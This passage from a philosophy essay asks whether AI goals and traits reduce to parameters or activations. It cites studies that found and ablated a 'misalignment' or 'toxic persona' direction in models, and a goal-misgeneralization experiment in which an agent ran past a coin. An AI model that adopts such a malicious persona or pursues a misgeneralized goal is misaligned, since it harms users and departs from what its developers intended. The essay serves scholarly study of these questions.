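For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) took v to be the difference between a model's average activity during misaligned answers and during harmless ones. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in versions of the model trained on different kinds of bad advice. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI found a similar feature in GPT-4o and associated it with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so.

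This is better evidence for an entity reduction than anything in the studies of preferences. If a trait is whatever state typically produces malicious answers, and activity in a certain direction is that state in a certain model, then the trait is activity in that direction in that model. It may be something else in a different model, just as pain may be different states in humans and octopuses. The experiments don't quite establish the identity, though. Cutting a lamp's cord turns off the light even though the cord isn't the light. Strengthening the feature as well as weakening it helps to answer this objection, but something further along might still produce the answers directly.

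It is also unclear whether the trait is a goal. A model with the goal of harming people and a model playing a villain might both give the malicious answers. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the model adjusts its behaviour to cause harm, for example by choosing a different method when the first one stops working. The fact that the model often gives malicious answers may therefore reduce to facts about its activity even if the model has no goal of causing harm.

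### Identical parameters and different goals

Externalists about content think that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. In Putnam's example, a distant planet is just like Earth except that its lakes are filled with XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. When someone on Earth wants water, she wants H₂O, while her counterpart on the other planet, whose brain is otherwise just like hers, wants XYZ.

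The same could be true of AI systems. Imagine two copies of a model with identical parameters, code and prompts, each told to protect "the account". One is connected to Ann's account and the other to Beth's. If the two accounts have the same balance and history, the copies may receive the same inputs and give the same outputs. It still seems natural to say that one is trying to protect Ann's money and the other Beth's.

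Training history might matter too. A frog snaps at small black dots, which are usually flies. Jerry Fodor asked whether it is snapping at flies or at black dots, since either aim would have fed its ancestors equally well. Some philosophers say that it aims at flies because catching flies helped its ancestors survive. On this view, if randomly generated parameters happened to match a trained model's, the resulting system would act exactly like the model but might have no goals. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, think instead that the frog's goal is not precisely about either flies or black dots.

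A system's training history doesn't always settle what its goal is, even when there is a clear answer. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. It had been rewarded in training for getting the coin, but we would hardly say it was trying to do that when it ran past the coin. When the coin was somewhere else in a small percentage of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. Here the parameters are a better guide to the goal than the purpose of the training is.

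Suppose two copies of an AI system have the same parameters, code and prompt, but one is connected to Ann's account and the other to Beth's. Internalists can reply to externalism by distinguishing the wide content of a goal, which depends on the surroundings, from its narrow content, which doesn't. One copy has the wide goal of protecting Ann's account and the other of protecting Beth's, but they share the narrow goal of protecting whichever account they are connected to. We can think of narrow content as a rule that gives a wide goal for each setting. The parameters, code and prompt can fix the whole rule, and the setting only determines how it applies. Internalists can add that the narrow goal fully explains what the copies do, since they would give the same outputs in response to the same inputs.

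This reply is fairly convincing for the accounts, because "whichever account I am connected to" is easy to state. It is less clear what the two people who want water have in common. "They both want the clear liquid in the lakes around them" does not answer this if what "lake" and "liquid" mean also depends on their surroundings. And anyone who wants to know whose money is at risk has to know the wide goal.

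So if externalism is true, the parameters alone don't fix every goal, but determinationism could still be true with a larger base that includes the system's surroundings and history. Externalism would also rule out one kind of entity reduction. The property of trying to protect Ann's account couldn't be identical to any property of the parameters, because both copies share all those properties but only one is trying to protect her account. Each copy's particular state of trying could still be a state of its computer, just as each genuine banknote is a piece of paper.
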